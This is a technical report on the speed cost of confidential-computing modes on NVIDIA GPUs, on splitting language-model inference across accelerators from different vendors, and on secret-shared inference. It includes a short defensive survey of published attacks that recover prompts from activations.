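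Zhu and colleagues reported an overhead below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for the largest model. Their figures fit a fixed delay per token. On the H100, confidential mode added about 0.6 milliseconds per token to the 8-billion-weight model and 0.7 to the 14-billion one, but the larger model's tokens took twice as long, so its percentage overhead was lower. The 70-billion-weight model, which the researchers had to compress to fit on one GPU, took about 400 milliseconds per token, so a delay of this size would be lost in measurement noise. That speed is only 2.5 tokens a second, which makes the result a poor guide to a commercial service. The wait for the first token grew by 18% to 26% for the two smaller models, or only 5 to 11 milliseconds.

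The ETH Zurich researchers found the same pattern on newer software, with the penalty falling from 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and prompts grew. They compared two rented machines, one confidential and one not, so differences between the machines might account for part of this small gap. Most of their work was on CPUs alone. Running Llama 2 in Intel's TDX on one processor was 5.5% to 10.7% slower than on an unprotected machine. Across two processors the slowdown rose to between 12% and 24%, partly because data passing between them must be encrypted. A confidential H100 was much faster than the CPU but up to twice as expensive per token for small jobs. The CPU's price advantage disappeared at a batch size of about 128, or with longer prompts.

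Wang and colleagues report larger gaps, of 11.5% to 20.2%. They divide the lost speed by the confidential rate, whereas the other researchers divide by the normal rate, which would give 10% to 17%. The server for the 30-billion-weight model reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 in normal mode. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in normal mode. An operator who tested only a lightly loaded server would miss this difference, so Wang and colleagues recommend planning for 15% to 25% more capacity.

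Wang and colleagues also sent ten requests a second to a Mistral server that could finish only about 1.5, and report that confidential mode lengthened the wait for the first token by 22%, from 280 to 341 seconds. Nearly all of that wait must have been queueing, so the increase is a poor measure of how quickly a confidential GPU processes a prompt. Their serving software, which they don't name, may well explain why they lost more speed than the ETH Zurich researchers did on the same type of GPU.

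### The settings behind the 30–40% penalty

The large slowdowns in the B200 study occur mainly because confidential mode disrupts overlap scheduling. Normally, the CPU prepares the next step while the GPU works on one token, and the finished token is copied back in the background. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for that copy to finish, so it can't prepare the next step in time and the GPU sits idle.

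SGLang 0.5.13 overlaps these tasks by default. When the unmodified version served Qwen3-8B on one B200, confidential mode reduced its speed by 34% with 16 simultaneous requests and 39% with 64. The penalty didn't shrink as the load grew, unlike in the worked example, because confidential mode removed the time savings from overlapping. At 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time, compared with 74% without confidential mode.

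The fix is to have a separate worker thread wait for the copy while the main program continues. This cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in normal mode. With this and related changes, a model with 72 billion weights lost less than 1% of its speed at every load from one to 32 requests, although the loss was still 6.5% in one test with long prompts and replies.

The second setting in the B200 study is eager mode, in which the CPU sends every launch separately. With a CUDA graph, the GPU instead replays a recorded sequence of launches on a single command. In the stripped-down test program, confidential mode made a step take 2.41 times as long with separate launches and 1.04 times as long with a full graph. In the worked example, vLLM still lost a third of its speed with graphs on because real serving software records only parts of the step.

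Using pinned memory also slows programs down in confidential mode. The operating system keeps pinned memory in place so that the GPU can fetch data from it directly, which is normally faster. Verma and Drean found that in confidential mode, pinned memory transferred data at only 4 to 11 gigabytes a second, compared with 15 for ordinary memory.

Yin and Wang disagree with the B200 study about why vLLM slows down in confidential mode. They tested a 27-billion-weight model on a B300 and rule out launches as the cause. When they turned off vLLM's version of overlap scheduling, its speed in confidential mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. Normal mode with the same setting reached 4,153, only about 1% more, so a large delay per launch is unlikely. A fixed delay per exchange could produce both sets of results, but developers should record more of each step in a graph if launches cause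 the slowdown, and change the scheduling if copies do.

Normal mode runs faster with overlap, at 4,522 tokens a second, so turning overlap off recovered 57% of the gap between confidential and normal mode. A worker thread did better, coming within 8.3% of normal speed with 512 requests, but Yin and Wang had to return the machine before they could repeat that test.

In June 2026, the Confidential.ai researchers wrote that the worker thread was not yet standard in the main serving programs. A customer who rents a confidential GPU and installs unmodified software could therefore lose a third of its speed without knowing why. NVIDIA tested a version of SGLang that included the worker thread and measured a speed loss of 1.0% to 7.5% on B300s with a 397-billion-parameter model. NVIDIA's headline figure was 98% of normal performance, which only two of the 14 test conditions reached.

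### Several GPUs, short replies and faster chips

With eight GPUs, the slowdown depends less on launches and more on how often the GPUs exchange data. The B200 study tested this with MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, using the study's recommended settings. During prefill, when the model reads the whole prompt, the GPUs exchange partial results for every token at once, and NVLink limits their speed. During decode, when the model produces the reply one token at a time, the GPUs exchange little, and other delays mostly hide the slowdown.

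The loss therefore shrinks as replies get longer. With 1,024-token prompts and 32 simultaneous requests, it was 14.4% for 256-token replies and 7.0% for 1,024-token replies. For 2,048-token replies, it was 1.1% in a single run, and 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of repeated runs. A service that classifies documents in one word would lose a larger share of its speed than one that writes reports.

The speed loss also depends on how the model is divided among the GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs must combine their results at each layer. Cutting MiniMax-M2.7 into four slices instead of eight reduced the loss from about 3% to 1.5% and kept 94% of the normal speed of eight GPUs. A related test shows why long prompts don't always reduce the loss. With the attention layers sliced, the loss grew from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000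 tokens. A different model, whose attention layers were not sliced, lost 11.1% with the short prompts and 1.9% with the long ones.

More simultaneous requests can also increase the slowdown on several GPUs, though they usually reduce it on one. MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs lost almost no speed with up to eight requests, but 5.4% with 64 or more. Training slows down more than inference. The B200 study reports losses of 10% to 13% with its recommended number format, and Verma and Drean report 18% to 32%.

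Confidential mode slows faster GPUs by a larger percentage because the delays it adds stay fixed while the arithmetic speeds up. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on a B300 with the same model and serving program. Zhu and colleagues had earlier found higher overheads on the H200 than on the H100. Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, could have the same problem unless NVIDIA shortens the delays. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" for Rubin but gives no measurement.

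*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest overhead for ordinary serving, 62.8% on an H200 with one request at a time and 35.0% with batches of 64. The test used a small model, a fast GPU, requests of only 128 tokens, and an early version of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program. Verma and Drean measured a penalty of about 1% with a much later version on a B300. They work for Tinfoil, which serves models inside enclaves and so benefits from a low figure, but they also report that confidential mode more than doubled the time per token for unmodified vLLM under light load.

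### AMD and Google hardware

None of these studies measured an AMD GPU or a Google TPU. In 2025, the ETH Zurich researchers called NVIDIA's the only accelerator enclave entering large-scale use, so there was little else to test. AMD's MI455X and Google's TPU 8tx are now alternatives on paper. Google claims almost no performance penalty for the 8tx, but that is a manufacturer's claim about its own product, like NVIDIA's 98%.

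NVIDIA's results can't simply be applied to the MI455X and the 8tx, for which results are missing. Arithmetic on both is probably almost as fast with protections on, if they guard their internal memory by access control as the H100 does. The delay added to exchanges with the CPU could be quite different, because both designs are meant to avoid the bounce buffer, a change that Yin and Wang expect would also shorten the delay on NVIDIA's GPUs. Traffic between accelerators could slow down more or less than it does on NVIDIA's GPUs, particularly in AMD's Helios rack, where it passes through Ethernet switches.

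A buyer could settle most of this as the B200 study did, by running the same model on the same machine with the protections on and then off. The buyer would need to record the serving program and its settings, because on NVIDIA's GPUs these changed the result more than the encryption did.

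## Dividing a model's layers or phases between unequal accelerators

When a model's layers are split between two vendors' accelerators, a thief must break both vendors' trust chains to get a working model, but the slower vendor's hardware can slow down the faster vendor's. The loss in throughput depends mostly on where the developer cuts the model. A phase split instead runs prefill on one vendor's chips and decode on the other's. It can be faster than a layer split, but it puts a full copy of the weights on each vendor's chips.

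### Where to cut the model

Suppose pool A, a group of GPUs from one vendor, can serve 100 requests a second when it runs the whole model, and pool B, from another vendor, can serve 60. If A holds only a fraction x of the layers, and every layer takes the same work, each request takes up only x times as much of A's time. A can then process 100/x requests a second. B holds the other layers and can process 60/(1 − x). Requests can't leave faster than the slower side handles them, so:

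Throughput = the smaller of 100/x and 60/(1 − x)

Suppose pool A can serve 100 requests a second running the whole model alone, and pool B can serve 60. If each holds half the layers, A can process 200 requests a second but B only 120, so the system serves 120 and A is idle 40% of the time. Moving layers from B to A speeds up B and slows down A. Throughput is highest when the two rates are equal, which happens when A holds 62.5% of the layers, and the system then serves 160 requests a second. Running a separate replica on each pool would also serve 160 in total. In general, if the pools run the whole model at speeds a and b, the best split puts a/(a + b) of the layers on A and gives a throughput of a + b.

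In principle, splitting a model by layers doesn't reduce throughput, but splitting it at the wrong layer reduces throughput a lot. The table shows the effect for an 80-layer model.

| Layers on A | Layers on B | A could process | B could process | Requests served per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 40 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| 50 | 30 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 60 | 20 | 133 | 240 | 133 |
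| 70 | 10 | 114 | 480 | 114 |

If A holds fewer than 32 layers, the two pools together are slower than A would be with the whole model to itself.

Memory can rule out the best cut. Suppose B has room for only 20 layers. A must then take the other 60, and the system serves 133 requests a second. But B couldn't hold a full copy of the model either, so replication would leave only A's 100 requests a second. A layer split can therefore be faster than replication when memory is short. The KV cache uses the same memory, so a pool that serves more users at once can hold fewer layers. *HeterMoE* (2025), a paper on training, reports an extreme case in which an older NVIDIA GPU, the V100, could not fit even one layer of a large model together with the intermediate results for a 28,000-token sequence.

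Confidential mode can also change where the best cut falls, because it may slow one side more than the other. The next table assumes it reduces a pool's speed by 20%.

| Which pool slows down | Throughput with the old cut (50 and 30 layers) | Throughput with the best new cut |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 160 | 160 (50 and 30) |
| B only | 128 | 148 (54 and 26) |
| A only | 128 | 139 (46 and 34) |
| Both | 128 | 128 (50 and 30) |

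A slowdown on one side of the split reduces throughput as much as the same slowdown on both sides, unless the operator moves the split. The slowdown from confidential mode depends largely on the serving software, so the operator would have to measure it on both sides, and again after a software update.

The operator should also measure each pool while it runs only its own share of the layers. Some delays in confidential mode occur once per step, however many layers the pool runs. A 1-millisecond delay adds 5% to a 20-millisecond step that runs all 80 layers, but 13% to the 7.5-millisecond step of a pool that runs only 30.

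A single split of the layers also has to suit both phases of inference. Prefill depends mainly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while decode depends more on how fast it reads memory, because every token requires reading the weights again. Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ShuntServe*, compare NVIDIA GPUs with different strengths. The L4 can do 121 trillion operations a second and read 300 gigabytes a second from memory, while the A10G can do 70 trillion and read 600. Judging by these specifications alone, a model divided between one L4 and one A10G should have 63% of its layers on the L4 for prefill but only 33% for decode. An even split would reach about 73% of the ideal speed in prefill and 67% in decode.

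### What crosses the cut

A layer split requires sending the activations at the cut, the numbers one layer passes to the next, between the two vendors' machines. A phase split requires sending the KV cache instead. The sizes of the activations and the cache follow from the shape of the model.

*OctoPipe* (2025) lists the Llama model with 70 billion weights as having 80 layers and a width of 8,192, meaning that 8,192 numbers represent each token between layers. This example assumes that the model also has eight key-value heads of size 128 and stores each number in 16 bits, or two bytes.

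- **Activations.** Each token sends 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes across the cut, or about 16 KB. A 100,000-token prompt sends about 1.6 GB.
- **KV cache.** In every layer, each token has a key and a value for each head, which makes 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers, or 4,096 bytes. Over 80 layers, that comes to about 328 KB per token. A 100,000-token prompt produces about 33 GB.

The KV cache is therefore 20 times as large. *HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 20 MB for 64 tokens of Llama 3.1 70B, which agrees with this calculation.

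| Speed of the transfer | Activations, 1.6 GB | KV cache, 33 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s, a fast network link | 0.03 s | 0.66 s |
| 11 GB/s, as measured from CPU to GPU on a confidential B300 | 0.15 s | 3.0 s |
| 3 GB/s, the limit reported between confidential H100 instances | 0.55 s | 11 s |

The lower rows matter because NVIDIA's confidential mode did not support GPUDirect RDMA as of August 2025, so data had to pass through the CPU's memory, which is slower. With a phase split, a user with a long prompt could then wait several extra seconds for the first token.

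Software can hide part of the wait by sending the data in pieces. In a layer split, the first pool can process a long prompt in chunks, so the second pool can start on one chunk while the first processes the next. For a model half as wide as this one, *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) puts the activations for a 2,048-token chunk at 16 MiB. This model would send 32 MiB per chunk, which takes less than a millisecond at 50 GB/s.

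### The delay on every output token

The wait during the reply is harder to hide. For each output token, A sends activations to B, and B sends back the chosen token so that A can start on the next one. The 16 KB of activations takes only a third of a microsecond to transfer at 50 GB/s, so almost all of the delay is the fixed time needed to send a message.

In *HetCCL*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured messages between chips from different vendors and estimated this fixed time at 0.10 to 0.40 milliseconds. Two messages would then add 0.2 to 0.8 milliseconds to each output token, or up to 0.8 seconds to a 1,000-token reply. With Gloo, an older communication library that copies the data through the CPUs, the fixed time was 1.73 milliseconds, which would add about 3.5 seconds to the same reply. Confidential mode would further delay each copy between CPU and GPU.

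The split also changes how fast each user's reply appears. Suppose A takes 10 milliseconds per token when it runs the whole model and B takes 16.7. At the best cut, each pool contributes 6.25 milliseconds, so every user waits 12.5 milliseconds per token plus the time for the messages. Under replication, users on A would get faster replies and users on B slower ones, but the average would be the same.

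A longer wait per token doesn't have to reduce throughput, because each pool can work on other requests while a message is on its way. A single request gains nothing from the second pool, since the pools take turns on it. The extra requests in progress need memory for their KV caches.

A phase split transfers the KV cache only once, before the reply starts. At 50 GB/s, moving the KV cache for the 100,000-token prompt takes about 0.62 seconds longer than moving the activations. The layer split's per-token delays add up to the same amount after roughly 800 to 3,100 output tokens, so the layer split spends less time on communication for shorter replies.

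Tensor parallelism across the two vendors' GPUs would be much slower, because the GPUs have to combine their results about twice per layer, or 160 times per token for an 80-layer model. Even at 0.1 milliseconds each, these exchanges would add 16 milliseconds to every token. Systems that mix vendors therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one vendor's pool.

### Experiments with mixed layers

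Most work on serving one model across different GPUs has used GPUs from a single vendor. Helix and Mélange, both from 2024, serve models on mixed types of NVIDIA GPU. ShuntServe, by Jeong and colleagues, also does this, running Llama 3.1 70B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of L4, A10G and L40S GPUs rented from Amazon's cloud. It estimates each GPU's speed from its arithmetic rate and memory speed, then searches for the division of layers with the highest throughput. It can also group several weak GPUs into one stage so that they keep pace with a strong one.

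ShuntServe reached up to 1.42 times the throughput of the best system designed for identical GPUs, and up to 1.35 times that of earlier systems designed for mixed ones. These results support the arithmetic above, since software that accounted for the differences between GPUs did much better than software that treated them alike. The results don't cover mixing GPUs from different companies.

The most direct test of splitting a model's layers between AMD and NVIDIA accelerators covers training, not serving. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) connected a server with eight NVIDIA H200s to one with eight AMD MI325Xs. They put 15 of the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the AMD server, and 12 of the 28 layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On Llama, the combined system's throughput was 98.2% of the NVIDIA server's and 0.9% higher than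 the AMD server's. On Qwen, it was 94.4% of the NVIDIA server's and 2.3% higher than the AMD server's.

These figures are presumably averages per GPU, since the mixed system has twice as many GPUs as either server alone. If so, the AMD server ran at about 97% of the NVIDIA server's speed on Llama and 92% on Qwen, and a perfect split of the work would have matched the average of the two servers' speeds. The mixed system was only about 0.5% slower than that average on Llama and 1.8% slower on Qwen.

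Hu and colleagues warn that a poor split can make the mixed system slower than even the slowest server on its own. The same happens per pool in the example with 100 and 60 requests a second. If A holds less than half of the layers, the two pools average fewer than 60 requests a second each, which is less than B serves alone.

The experiment is encouraging, but it used small models and two kinds of GPU that were almost equally fast, which made the split easy to balance. Training also sends data in large, regular batches, so the fixed delay of each message matters less than it would when generating one token at a time. The MI325X is older than AMD's first GPU with an enclave, so the experiment couldn't have tested a confidential split.

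### Prefill on one vendor's chips, decode on another's

In a phase split, each pool does all of one phase, so there is no fraction x to adjust. The operator can only change how many machines each pool has. The split's throughput is the smaller of the first pool's prefill rate and the second pool's decode rate.

Suppose A could do 250 prefills or 167 decodes a second, and B could do 90 prefills or 180 decodes. If each chip runs both phases, A still serves 100 requests a second and B 60. If A does the prefill and B the decode, the system serves 180 requests a second, more than the 160 of a perfect layer split or two replicas. If B does the prefill instead, it serves only 90. A phase split can therefore beat replication, but only if the operator gives each chip the phase it is relatively better at. With the better assignment, A would still be idle 28% of the time, and could use that time to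 serve another 28 requests a second by itself.

Three research groups have tested phase splits between vendors on real hardware, and two of them used accelerators from Tenstorrent, whose chips use cheaper memory than data-centre GPUs do. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HBM Is Not All You Need*, ran prefill on the Tenstorrent chips, while Park and colleagues ran decode on them.

| Experiment | Prefill | Decode | Model | Result |
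|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, June 2026 | Four Tenstorrent p150s | One NVIDIA A100 | Four Qwen3 models, 4 to 32 billion weights | 1.85 to 3.2 times the useful throughput of two A100s on the three larger models, about half on the smallest |
| Park and colleagues, October 2026 | Four NVIDIA A100s | Four Tenstorrent p150a boards | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0.5% less output than A100s alone for chat, 7.9% less for summaries |
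| Wang, Chang and colleagues, May 2026 | One NVIDIA A800 and one chip from an unnamed vendor, phases not specified | | Qwen2, 7 billion weights | 33% less throughput than two A800s |

The two Tenstorrent experiments found similar prefill speeds per board relative to an A100, although their results look contradictory. In Park and colleagues' measurements, four A100s did prefill 2.5 times as fast as four Tenstorrent boards, so each board was about 0.4 times as fast as an A100. In Wei and colleagues' measurements, four Tenstorrent cards did prefill on a 32-billion-weight model about 1.35 times as fast as one A100, so each card was about a third as fast. Wei and colleagues made up for the slower chip by using four cards for each GPU, which they could afford because they price a card at a twelfth of an A100. The gap was much smaller in decode, where Park and colleagues found the A100s only 1.16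 times as fast.

The gains that Wei and colleagues report should be interpreted carefully. "Useful throughput" counts requests that meet targets for both the time to the first token and the speed of the reply, and at least 90% of requests had to meet them. The mixed system also had four chips for prefill, while the A100 system had one. With the smallest model and 512-token prompts, the A100 system handled 45.6 requests a second and the mixed system 24, because a single A100 finished prefill so quickly. Per dollar, the A100 system's lead shrank to about 20%.

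Park and colleagues also tested sending the KV cache through the CPUs' memory. The mixed system then missed its chat target of 2 seconds to the first token so often that it failed even at the lowest request rate. With HAWK, their direct transfer method, it could handle almost as many requests as the A100s alone. HAWK moved 2.56 GB about 25 times as fast as the route through the CPUs.

HAWK is fast because a network card writes directly into the accelerator's memory, but an enclave has to block that kind of outside access. A confidential phase split would need either network cards that the enclaves on both sides can admit or a slower route like the one that failed. AMD says that confidential computing in Helios covers the network card, but it has published no measurements. NVIDIA would also have to support a compatible arrangement at the other end.

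A low-end GPU used for decode can become a bottleneck even when both GPUs come from the same vendor. *Cronus* (2025) describes a low-end decode GPU running short of memory for the KV cache while the high-end prefill GPU sits idle waiting for it. With less memory, the decode pool can hold fewer conversations at once, whatever its speed.

Cloud companies have started to plan such products. In March, Amazon (2026) announced that its Bedrock service would run prefill on Trainium and decode on the CS-3, a system from the chip company Cerebras, within a couple of months. Amazon promised results "an order of magnitude faster" than what was available, but gave no measurements. It also said that the Cerebras systems would have the same security and isolation as Trainium instances because both would run on its Nitro System. Both makers' chips would therefore rely on the same Nitro assurances, so a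 customer would not get fully disjoint trust chains.

### What has to match

**Number formats.** Each vendor's chips run fastest in that vendor's preferred low-precision formats. Wei and colleagues list FP8 and then NVFP4 for recent NVIDIA GPUs, and FP8 and then MXFP4 for AMD's. In a post on serving MiniMax-M3, AMD compares its MI355X running in 4-bit with NVIDIA's B200 in 8-bit, so published speed comparisons can involve different versions of the weights.

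The Tenstorrent chips in Wei and colleagues' system write the KV cache in an 8-bit format that NVIDIA's software can't read. Converting it to 16 bits before sending would double the traffic, so the system sends the 8-bit data and the A100 converts it while reading. This takes about 1.5 milliseconds per request, compared with 72 milliseconds for a simple conversion.

**Numerical differences.** Chips round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Small differences where the model is divided could in principle change which token it chooses. Published tests have found little harm. Hu and colleagues found that training error followed almost the same curve on the mixed system as on each vendor's hardware alone. Park and colleagues compared summaries using three variants of a standard quality score, and the mixed system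 scored between 2.3% lower and 3.1% higher than the GPUs.

Wei and colleagues report "no measurable quality loss" on mathematics problems, and argue that decoding in 8 bits as well would reduce accuracy. Their results support the second claim only for the larger model. On one test, the 8-billion-weight model scored 75.3 with 8 bits throughout, 67.8 with 16 bits and 66.7 with the mixed system. The unexpectedly large advantage for 8 bits suggests that the tests are too noisy to detect a small loss.

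NVIDIA's software expects the KV cache in rows, while Tenstorrent's chips store it in tiles of 32 by 32 numbers, spread over several memory channels. Sending each small piece directly would take about 80,000 separate transfers for a 64-token prompt, according to Park and colleagues. HAWK first groups the pieces by memory channel and then sends them in a few large blocks. When the researchers used one ordinary buffer instead, some channels filled before others and the system ran out of memory.

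The two sides may also divide the model among different numbers of chips. *Disaggregated Prefill and Decoding Inference System for Large Language Model Serving* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that merges or splits pieces of the cache to fit, for example when four chips do the prefill and two do the decode. Wei and colleagues point out that this design was evaluated in simulation.

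The programs that run on a GPU, called kernels, are specific to its hardware, and AMD and NVIDIA have separate kernel libraries for attention and matrix multiplication. An operator that splits a model between the two vendors has to test and tune both sets of kernels, and a new type of layer may run well on one vendor's GPUs months before the other's.

NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs, can't communicate with RCCL, AMD's equivalent. HetCCL therefore uses each vendor's library within that vendor's pool of GPUs and handles only the traffic between pools itself. Hu and colleagues take a similar approach. They report that their training runs often hung until they had done extensive debugging, even though the two libraries have similar commands.

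The libraries also differ in speed. Meta's engineers report in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) that RCCL was at first only half as fast as NCCL for their training on MI350X GPUs. One cause was a method that wrote 128 bytes at a time, which AMD's GPUs had to split in two because they handle memory in 64-byte units. After fixes for this and other problems, RCCL came within 10% to 15% of NCCL's speed. A developer who measures an AMD pool before such tuning would give it too few layers.

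### What each side can see

In the example, the best layer split gives the faster vendor 50 layers and the slower vendor 30. A developer who trusts the slower vendor more could give it extra layers, but an even split would reduce throughput from 160 requests a second to 120.

A phase split protects the weights no better than replication does, because both pools need every layer. It protects users less, because the prefill pool processes every prompt, and the decode pool receives the KV cache for every prompt and generates nearly all of each reply.

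Neither kind of split hides the text if an enclave is broken, because both sides need readable activations to compute on. Several research groups have shown how to turn activations back into text, so the second pool in a layer split can expose the prompt even though it receives only activations from the middle of the model and never the words.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always lead to different activations. Its algorithm, SipIt, uses this to recover a prompt from its activations one token at a time. It runs candidates for the first token through the model's early layers, keeps the one whose activations match the observed ones, and then searches for the next token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most 128,000 attempts per position, whereas guessing a whole prompt at once would be infeasible.

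*What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes an attack that works on all the positions together. It starts with a guess at the prompt's token embeddings and adjusts them until the early layers produce the observed activations. The attacker only needs data the server receives in normal operation, so there is no unusual behaviour to notice.

Cutting the model at a later layer doesn't prevent the prompt from being recovered. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from a model's internal states, and tests the attacks on medical conversations and requests for help with code. Adding noise to the activations didn't stop the attack from recovering text with a similar meaning, even when the noise badly damaged the model's answers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) covers activations from the last layer.

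In a layer split, someone who has broken only pool B's chain is at a disadvantage, because SipIt and the attack in *What Does the Server See?* both need the early layers, which are in pool A. Other attacks don't need them. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes one kind of attacker who sends his own prompts through the system, records the activations that reach his part of it, and trains a program to recover words from activations. An intruder in pool B could do this by signing up as an ordinary customer. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* also includes attacks that don't require the model's weights.

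Activations need as much protection in transit as the prompt itself. The enclaves can encrypt them for each other once each has checked the other's attestation. But an operator who forged an attestation, as TEE.fail made possible, could connect one accelerator pool to a fake version of the other and read everything sent to it. Keeping the text secret even after one side is compromised would require secret-shared inference.

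## Running a secret-shared model on unequal accelerators

Secret-shared inference protects both the weights and the users' text from an attacker who has broken only one vendor's trust chain, but it is much slower than the other arrangements. The cryptography slows both machines, and the faster one has to wait for the slower one.

### Multiplying numbers that neither machine can read

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that two machines hold shares and work with remainders after division by 100. A weight of 7 could be split into the shares 82 and 25, which add up to 107, and a prompt value of 6 into 31 and 75. To add the two values, each machine adds its own shares. Machine 1 gets 113, which leaves 13, and machine 2 gets 100, which leaves 0, so the results add up to 13. To multiply a secret by a number they both know, each machine multiplies its own share. Neither operation requires the machines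 to exchange messages.

Multiplying two secrets is harder. The product (82 + 25) × (31 + 75) expands into four smaller products. Machine 1 can compute 82 × 31 and machine 2 can compute 25 × 75, but the other two need one share from each machine, and sending a share across would reveal the secret to the other machine. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, two random numbers and their product. A third party, the dealer, prepares the triple in advance and gives each machine shares of it. Here the random numbers are 13 and 24, and their product is 312, which is 12 modulo 100.

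| Value | Machine 1's share | Machine 2's share | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 82 | 25 | 7 |
| Prompt value | 31 | 75 | 6 |
| First random number | 50 | 63 | 13 |
| Second random number | 91 | 33 | 24 |
| Product of the random numbers | 70 | 42 | 12 |
| Weight minus first random number | 32 | 62 | 94 |
| Prompt value minus second random number | 40 | 42 | 82 |
| Weight times prompt value | 32 | 10 | 42 |

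The machines send each other their shares of the two differences, so both learn 94 and 82. These reveal nothing about 7 and 6, because only the dealer knows 13 and 24. Each machine then takes its share of the 12 and adds 94 times its share of the second random number and 82 times its share of the first. Machine 1 also adds 94 × 82. The results, 32 and 10, add up to 42, which is 7 × 6. A triple is safe to use only once, because using it again would reveal the difference between two secrets.

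Comparisons also require the machines to exchange messages. If the remainders from 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers, −7 is stored as 93. Machine 1 might hold 82 whether the secret is 7 or −7, with machine 2 holding 25 in the first case and 11 in the second, so machine 1's share alone doesn't reveal the sign. Language models need comparisons in the steps between their matrix multiplications, such as the softmax function that turns attention scores into proportions.

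The fastest GPU systems handle comparisons with function secret sharing. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The dealer picks a random mask and gives each machine a share of it, together with a key that hides the comparison. The machines add the mask to the secret and reveal only the sum. Each evaluates its own key on that sum, and the two outputs combine into the answer. Evaluating a key requires no messages, but it takes 63 sequential encryption steps. ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, needs three rounds of messages in all.

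### The slower machine sets the pace

In a layer split, the operator can give the faster pool more layers. With secret sharing, each pool computes on its shares of the whole model, so the operator can't shift work to the faster pool. The pools that served 100 and 60 requests a second in the layer-split example could serve at most 60 together, compared with 160 as separate replicas. If the cryptography makes each machine's work k times slower, the pair serves 60/k requests a second, and separate replicas would serve 160 ÷ (60/k), or about 2.7k, times as many.

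Two equal pools would still have an overhead of 2k, because both have to work on every request. The rest of the 2.7 comes from the mismatch, which an operator could remove by adding machines to the slower pool until it also reached 100. Without those machines, the faster pool would be idle 40% of the time. It could run other models then, but it couldn't run an ordinary copy of the same model without exposing the weights. If confidential mode slowed the slower pool by 20%, the ceiling would fall from 60 to 48, but the same slowdown in the faster pool would not change the ceiling.

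Ni and Wang (2020), in *Performance Evaluation of Secure Multi-party Computation on Heterogeneous Nodes*, measured how much a slow machine delays a faster one, using ordinary processors. Their two-party program computed the inner product of two lists of 131,072 numbers. Two fast Xeon machines took 52 milliseconds, two slow Atom machines took 155, and one of each took 157. In the mixed pair, the Xeon spent 63% of the time waiting.

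With lists of only 128 numbers, the machines spent most of their time on messages, so their speeds mattered less. Accelerator speeds also matter less on a slow network. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports running BERT-base, a small language model, on two GPUs, apparently in one workstation. Computation took 1.02 of the 1.15 seconds. If one GPU ran at 60% of the other's speed, the run would take about 1.8 seconds, or 59% longer. The paper projects a total of 3.36 seconds on a local network that carries 1 gigabyte a second, where the slower GPU would add only about 20%. A slower vendor's chips therefore cause a larger relative slowdown on a faster network.

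A good network may be hard to arrange, however, if the two pools belong to separate operators in different buildings. Ma and colleagues project 9.94 seconds for one run over a 400-megabyte-per-second connection with a 4-millisecond round trip. Their two projections imply about 1,100 rounds of messages per run. At 10 milliseconds a round, network delay alone would take 11 seconds.

### Integers on chips built for low-precision arithmetic

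Real systems take remainders after dividing by a number much larger than 100. Pentyala and colleagues use 2^64, which suits computers because 64-bit arithmetic automatically discards any bits beyond the 64th. They multiply each fraction by 65,536 and round the result to a whole number, so 1.5 becomes 98,304. After two such numbers are multiplied, each machine has to divide its share of the result by 65,536 to restore the original scale.

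A share is equally likely to be any 64-bit number, however small the secret is. Modern accelerators get much of their speed from storing weights in 8 or even 4 bits, but each machine's share of a 4-bit weight still takes 64 bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes 70 GB at one byte per weight, but its shares would take 560 GB on each vendor's side, more than the 432 GB of memory on AMD's MI455X.

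The arithmetic of secret sharing is also a poor match for GPUs. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the circuits that speed up matrix multiplication, handle floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers, but not 64-bit integers. Using 64-bit floating-point numbers doesn't directly solve the problem, because they represent every integer exactly only up to 2^53, and a single rounding error in a share can ruin the result.

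Pentyala and colleagues use a method from the earlier system CryptGPU that works like long multiplication. It splits each 64-bit number into four 16-bit pieces, which gives 16 products. Six are multiples of 2^64 and can be discarded, leaving 10 matrix products in double precision where an ordinary model needs one in low precision. Another version uses 8-bit pieces to run on the tensor cores, but needs 36 products.

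Whole-number arithmetic is exact, so AMD and NVIDIA chips in a mixed deployment should produce identical results, avoiding the small rounding differences that can arise in a layer split.

Software can widen the gap between the vendors' chips. Pentyala and colleagues wrote a specialized program for comparisons in NVIDIA's CUDA. At 512 predictions per batch, it took 10.0 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 32.1 for a version written in the general-purpose PyTorch library. If an AMD partner had only the PyTorch version, the NVIDIA side would have to wait for its partner, and the pair would take about 32 milliseconds per prediction.

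### How fast the best systems run

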